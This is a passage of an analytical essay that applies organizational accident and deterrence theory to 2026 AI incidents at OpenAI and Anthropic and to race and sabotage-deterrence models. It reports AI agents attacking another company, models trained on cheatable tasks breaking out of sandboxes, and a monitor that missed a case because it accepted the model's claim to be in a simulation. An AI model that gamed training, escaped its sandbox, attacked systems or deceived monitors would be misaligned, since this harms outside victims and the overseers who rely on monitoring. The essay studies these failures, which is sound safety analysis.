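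But a company's routines partly shape how its model behaves. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had cheated more as its training went on, because the training process sometimes rewarded cheating. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

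Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model without this training misbehaved less. This is good evidence that careless training can cause such conduct, but it doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during training.

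### High reliability practice in AI companies

High reliability theorists would look first at who can stop the work, as any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can. OpenAI's on-call staff considered stopping the test in June but advised against stopping it, and the company has not explained why. A critic complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the technical report contains no employee reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff lacked authority, felt pressure to keep the test running, or thought the agents were harmless.

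OpenAI has since changed its default so that, after the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The rule is sensible because a company that stops a test by mistake loses only time and money. The always/never dilemma is therefore much milder in AI testing than in nuclear forces, although time and money matter a lot to companies in close competition.

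Both companies have made some of these sacrifices. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Anthropic had acted earlier, in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Yet in this large effort, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. A company can sincerely give safety a high priority and still have an accident in an activity it considers part of its safety work.

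Anthropic also had less redundancy than it appeared to have. The company admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment. It has since added several layers, including software that blocks suspicious actions and ends the task. But a monitor that relies on the model's account can repeat the model's mistake. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

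### Outside investigators

Sagan thought that organizations learn badly when they investigate themselves. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read messages and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI brought them back twice to see more data.

Their access was limited. OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The message boards in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. The researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. Because they had so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most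 of it. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR was therefore well placed to explain what the agents did, but not why the company missed the warnings. OpenAI's own report is almost the only source on that. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions. OpenAI's later dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had dealt with METR, could discourage employees as well.

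Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with a possible extension.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. An assurance based on limited capability becomes less reliable as models improve. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

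### Would reporting deadlines have helped?

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary EU code from 2025 suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

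These deadlines would have changed little in the largest cases of 2026, because the companies disclosed them fairly quickly once they knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted those affected from 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The long delays came before the companies discovered the incidents, and a reporting deadline starts only after discovery. A company that monitors its tests poorly could therefore comply with the law for months while its models broke into other people's systems.

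The definitions may also be too narrow. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A false police tip would not count, and it is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would. Much of what Sagan learned about nuclear forces came from events that harmed nobody, so a law that leaves out such events misses much of the evidence.

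Independent audits could shorten the delay before discovery. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who asked in early 2026 which activities Anthropic monitored might have noticed that outside tests were not among them. But annual audits are infrequent when a company can release several models in a year.

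### Can AI companies learn from small accidents?

A more hopeful reply to the accident theorists is that AI companies have many incidents that everyone survives, so they can learn in a way nuclear forces never could. No nuclear command has had an accidental nuclear explosion to study, and secrecy limited what the commands learned from close calls.

The events of 2026 support this reply. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents within three days. Investigators could read what the agents had written as they worked, whereas Sagan had to reconstruct people's thinking from reports and memories. Anthropic could also rerun an incident from the middle with one detail changed, which nobody can do with the bomber crash at Thule. Anthropic published a full record of the Mythos 5 case so that others could study it.

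NASA's record with damaged O-rings shows, though, that an organization can have many chances to learn and still not learn. OpenAI had warning signs in the message boards of May, the alarm of June and the failure of the package store in July. It restarted the tests or let them continue after each sign it noticed. It learned the lesson only after the agents had harmed another company and that company had told the public.

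Lessons from today's models may also not apply to later ones. Anthropic's newer models did better in the simulated test, but whenever they took a harmful action, they first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The company therefore can't be sure how they would behave in a real one.

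## What happens to theories of AI races and AI deterrence if the actors are organizations?

Two well-known theories about competition in AI treat each competitor as a single actor, as deterrence theory does. One is a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI, and the other is a proposal that states should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Both predict what a company or state will do from what it wants. But what a company does can differ a lot from what its leaders chose, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents in 2026 during tests that nobody was properly watching.

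### A race with one decision per team

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

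Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team chooses

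s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to four examples.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
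| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always reduce the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams at the time didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

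### When a company delivers less safety than it chose

In the model, a company that chooses a level of safety gets that level. Suppose instead that every company delivers only 80% (an invented figure) of the safety it chose, because some monitors are switched off or some tests are badly built. In the table's first example, if no company knows any company's capability, including its own, they choose a safety level of 0.5 but deliver 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. In the third example, where enmity is lower, they choose complete safety but deliver 0.8, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%.

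The shortfall therefore adds the most risk in cases where the model predicts the least risk. Reducing enmity makes companies choose more safety, but it does not close the gap between the safety they plan and the safety they achieve. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge. This would reduce the number of competitors, but the merged organizations would be larger and might be harder to run safely.

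Companies that knew about the shortfall might try to make up for it. If each loses a fixed amount of safety, then by the same calculation all of them would raise s by exactly that amount, as long as s stays below 1. If each loses a fixed share, they would not raise s at all, because precautions would protect less but winning would also be worth less, and the two effects would cancel out. In either case, a company can respond only to a shortfall it knows about, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the first of its models' break-ins.

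Carelessness can also help a company win. Suppose the leaders of two companies both choose a safety level of 0.5, but staff at one take shortcuts that lower its safety to 0.3 and speed up its work. If µ is 1, the careless company wins 68% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 64%. The company with less control over its staff is more likely to win, even though the leaders of both chose the same safety level.

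### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The race model's result about information is awkward for anyone who wants rival states to watch each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the best-known proposal of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that pursued it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

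Hendrycks and colleagues start with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled it might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would be under threat either way, so they would try to stop the project before it finished. The activity most worth stopping is what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. If this made research even ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

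*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. Data centres are hard to protect because building them underground would take three to five times as long.

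Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after being attacked, as in nuclear deterrence. Each of Sagan's three requirements for stable deterrence would therefore mean something different under MAIM.

| Nuclear deterrence needs | MAIM needs |
|---|---|
| No preventive attack on a rival that is still building its arsenal | A believable threat of preventive attack |
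| Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that stay vulnerable, and means of sabotage that survive the target's security work |
| No accidental or unauthorized use of weapons | No accidental or unauthorized sabotage |

Sagan thought military officers' tendency to favour attacking early was dangerous. Under MAIM, the same tendency would make the threat of attack more believable but would also make an unnecessary attack more likely.

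Some critics doubt that superintelligence would be so decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that no state could be confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in one strike, partly because nobody can test such an operation in advance, and Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. Fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible.

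In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work at about 25%, by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney acknowledges that he treats both countries as unified actors, which he finds somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions.

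### Can a rival recognize a dangerous project?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips, computing power and data centres but may miss a new algorithm that matters just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. The United States might take chips meant for a nationwide cloud service as evidence of a superintelligence project, or overlook a breakthrough in an ordinary-looking laboratory. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information about its progress.

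Allison's Model II makes this problem look worse. Intelligence agencies have well-practised methods for finding and counting large objects, so they will probably keep watching data centres even if the important changes happen in software. An intelligence recursion is hard to recognize even from a company's own statements, as Google's two accounts of its progress showed. Google was clearly not running a recursion in 2026, because people still guided most of its code changes. But if the share that people guide falls a little every month, no month will be the obvious time for a rival to act.

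Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could also keep talking to clarify what they would not accept. Another critic, David Abecassis, worried that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections range from months to years.

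The comparison with the power grid only partly works, because someone has to order an attack on a grid and will know that it is a serious step. A company could automate its research through thousands of small decisions by engineers, none of whom thinks they are starting a recursion. A vague threat may deter leaders from ordering something dangerous, but it does little to stop an organization from doing it gradually, without anyone ordering it.

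Inspections would help, though the race model implies that learning more about a rival's capability can make a team less careful. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues instead that a more open race could reduce miscalculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspector examine a data centre's code and report only whether the site is developing a forbidden kind of model. This could partly reconcile the two positions, because the rival would learn whether the project complied with an agreement without learning how good its models were.

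### Can leaders order limited sabotage?

Several critics doubted that governments would have the foresight to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on them, because this is already their job. This is a good Model II argument because it relies on what these organizations routinely do, not on unusually wise leaders.

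But the same organizations could make sabotage hard to limit. A cyber unit prepares ways into particular computer systems, but a routine security update can close them, so the unit has a reason to recommend using them soon. An intelligence agency with access to the same system may prefer to keep watching, because an attack would reveal its presence. Under Model III, the timing of an attack would depend on which of them won the argument as well as on how dangerous the rival's project was.

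Sabotage may also spread further than intended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert attacks they describe to Stuxnet, a computer program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Stuxnet also infected many computers outside its target, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

An attack might even happen without anyone ordering it. For several days, OpenAI did not know that its own test had caused the attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, Chinese officials would have had strong evidence of an American attack on China's AI industry, and American officials would have truthfully denied ordering it.

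### Was it sabotage at all?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that states might not be able to identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. They are right that the risk discourages the project, but a government that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country, and a government may also retaliate after an accident that it mistakes for an attack.

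*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. It also observes that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". These points are in tension, because a covert attack that passes for a malfunction does not warn the target to stop. Once states expect such attacks, they also have more reason to suspect that an ordinary malfunction is sabotage.

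Fearon describes a similar uncertainty in military computer systems. When a system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy or the owner's own mistake caused the failure. He thinks this could slightly favour peace if it affects both sides equally, because neither side would trust its systems enough to start a war. That may be true of a planned invasion, but it is less reassuring when a state thinks it is already under attack.

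### Seven failures in a week

A series of outages in November 2026 shows how hard the distinction could be to draw. The table combines the accounts in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026).

| November 2026 | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
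| 11 or 12 (accounts differ) | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that began in the summer |
| 13 | Air traffic communications, halting departures across the country for over four hours | A data overload involving a new router |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
| 16 | United Airlines' internal systems | An internal failure |
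| 17 | A National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified messages | Maintenance, including security patches |
| 17 | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott's website and app | A technical problem |

Officials found no common cause and no attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress this was "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor".

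Suppose, however, that the United States had been running an AI project that it expected China to sabotage. A covert saboteur would want investigators to find causes like a defective update, an overloaded router and a software bug. The failure of the NSA's network could have looked like an attempt to blind the government before a worse attack. Two real attacks also occurred that month. On 16 November, researchers uncovered malicious code that hackers had spread through Optimizely, a company whose software runs on many large websites, and the press later reported a breach of an unclassified CIA system. No evidence linked either attack to the outages, but a suspicious analyst could easily have treated them as confirmation of sabotage.

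Official denials might not have helped. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of foreign involvement, but AP's *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026) notes that he was about to travel to meet the Chinese and Russian presidents. A sceptic could suspect him of protecting the talks. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was only "98 percent" certain. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) complains that officials had no unified message. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that the failures could be a coincidence, even though there was no policy of mutual sabotage.

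Hawley's doubt was reasonable, but a cluster of failures is better evidence that something has changed than that an enemy caused the change. The cause can be ordinary. Suppose, using invented figures, that outages of this size are independent and happen once a week on average. Seven or more would happen in about one week in 12,000. If many organizations are hurrying to install security patches and the average rises to three a week, the chance of seven or more in a week is about 3%, or 400 times higher. Clayton did blame patches for the NSA's outage, and he suggested that other organizations had run into unexpected problems while making security upgrades. Nobody has shown that such upgrades caused every outage, and Microsoft said that its outage did not come from AI.

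The government did not retaliate against anyone, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's confidence that states can manage such risks. But this was an easy test, because no AI project was among the seven failures and no rival had threatened sabotage. Five of the seven were at private companies, so much of the evidence about their causes was privately held. Under MAIM, China would have known that it was innocent but not whether Washington believed this. AI Frontiers describes how each side might then strike first because it expected the other to.

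Mullin planned to ask companies to tell the government about large patches before installing them. These notices would give officials an innocent explanation to check, as satellite notices would have done for the Moorestown radar station in October 1962 had it received them.

### Does the threat reach the people building AI?

Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its AI project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged. In the simple model of deterrence, a threat works when

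r > G/(G + C),

where r is now the chance of successful sabotage, G is the gain if the project succeeds and C is the extra loss if sabotage stops it. If sabotage costs no more than giving up, C is zero and the threat works only if sabotage is certain. If C is a quarter of G, the chance of sabotage must be above 80%. A nuclear threat can work at 1% because the loss is so much larger than the gain.

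Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it only slows a determined rival. Protecting a project from sabotage diverts money from research, and a state that refuses inspections while fortifying its data centres reveals something about its intentions. They also expect the escalation ladder to raise C, because a state that ignores minor sabotage risks a missile strike. This strengthens deterrence only by making a wider war more likely if deterrence fails.

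In the United States, the gains and losses would also fall on different people, because a company's executives and shareholders would receive much of the gain while the government would have to deal with the conflict. A Chinese threat to Washington can restrain an American company only if Washington knows what the company is doing and can stop it. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model very quickly, but its order also shut out Americans. Delaney expects the government to take more control of AI development if China starts attacking it. That is plausible, but control that comes after the first attack is too late to prevent that attack.

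Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They could let American companies take the lead and then copy them, or they might doubt that Washington could control superintelligence built by a private laboratory. A divided United States could seem less likely to dominate China, but also more likely to lose control of its AI.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Rehman discusses the limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret, isolated programmes, but private companies lead the development of AI. He warns that companies might act on their own in a crisis, for example by refusing to share technology with the US government or spying on foreign competitors. He contrasts this with the Cold War, when deterrence theory developed against a "stabilizing backdrop of unitary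 state actors exerting tight control" over their arsenals. The evidence collected by Allison, Blair and Sagan shows that this control was much looser than Rehman implies. Private ownership therefore worsens a problem that the superpowers already had.

The threshold is also less clear for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence at first, even though a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Rehman expects no equivalent signal for superintelligence. Governments and companies may also need years to put a powerful AI to use, as they did with electricity, so it might not change the balance of power immediately.

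The damage from an attack under MAIM, however, is easier to reverse than the damage from a nuclear strike, which is an advantage. If a saboteur ruins a training run, engineers can often restart it from an earlier copy of the model. A state that attacked by mistake could apologize and pay compensation, and both sides might learn from early incidents in a way that nuclear powers could not. But leaders may also be quicker to order an attack on weak evidence if they think the damage will be temporary. Some of the damage would also be permanent, since missile strikes kill people and nobody can take back a stolen model.

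Nuclear states also have established rules about who can order an attack, even if pre-delegation and missing locks have sometimes weakened them. No settled equivalent exists for sabotaging AI. Intelligence agencies, cyber units and special forces could each carry out part of the escalation ladder, and they might disagree about whether corrupting a training run counts as spying or as an attack. Rehman suggests that governments publicly declare some private laboratories off limits. Without such rules, a company's own engineers might be the first to decide how to respond to an apparent attack. They could shut down their systems, investigate or hit back before any official knew about it.
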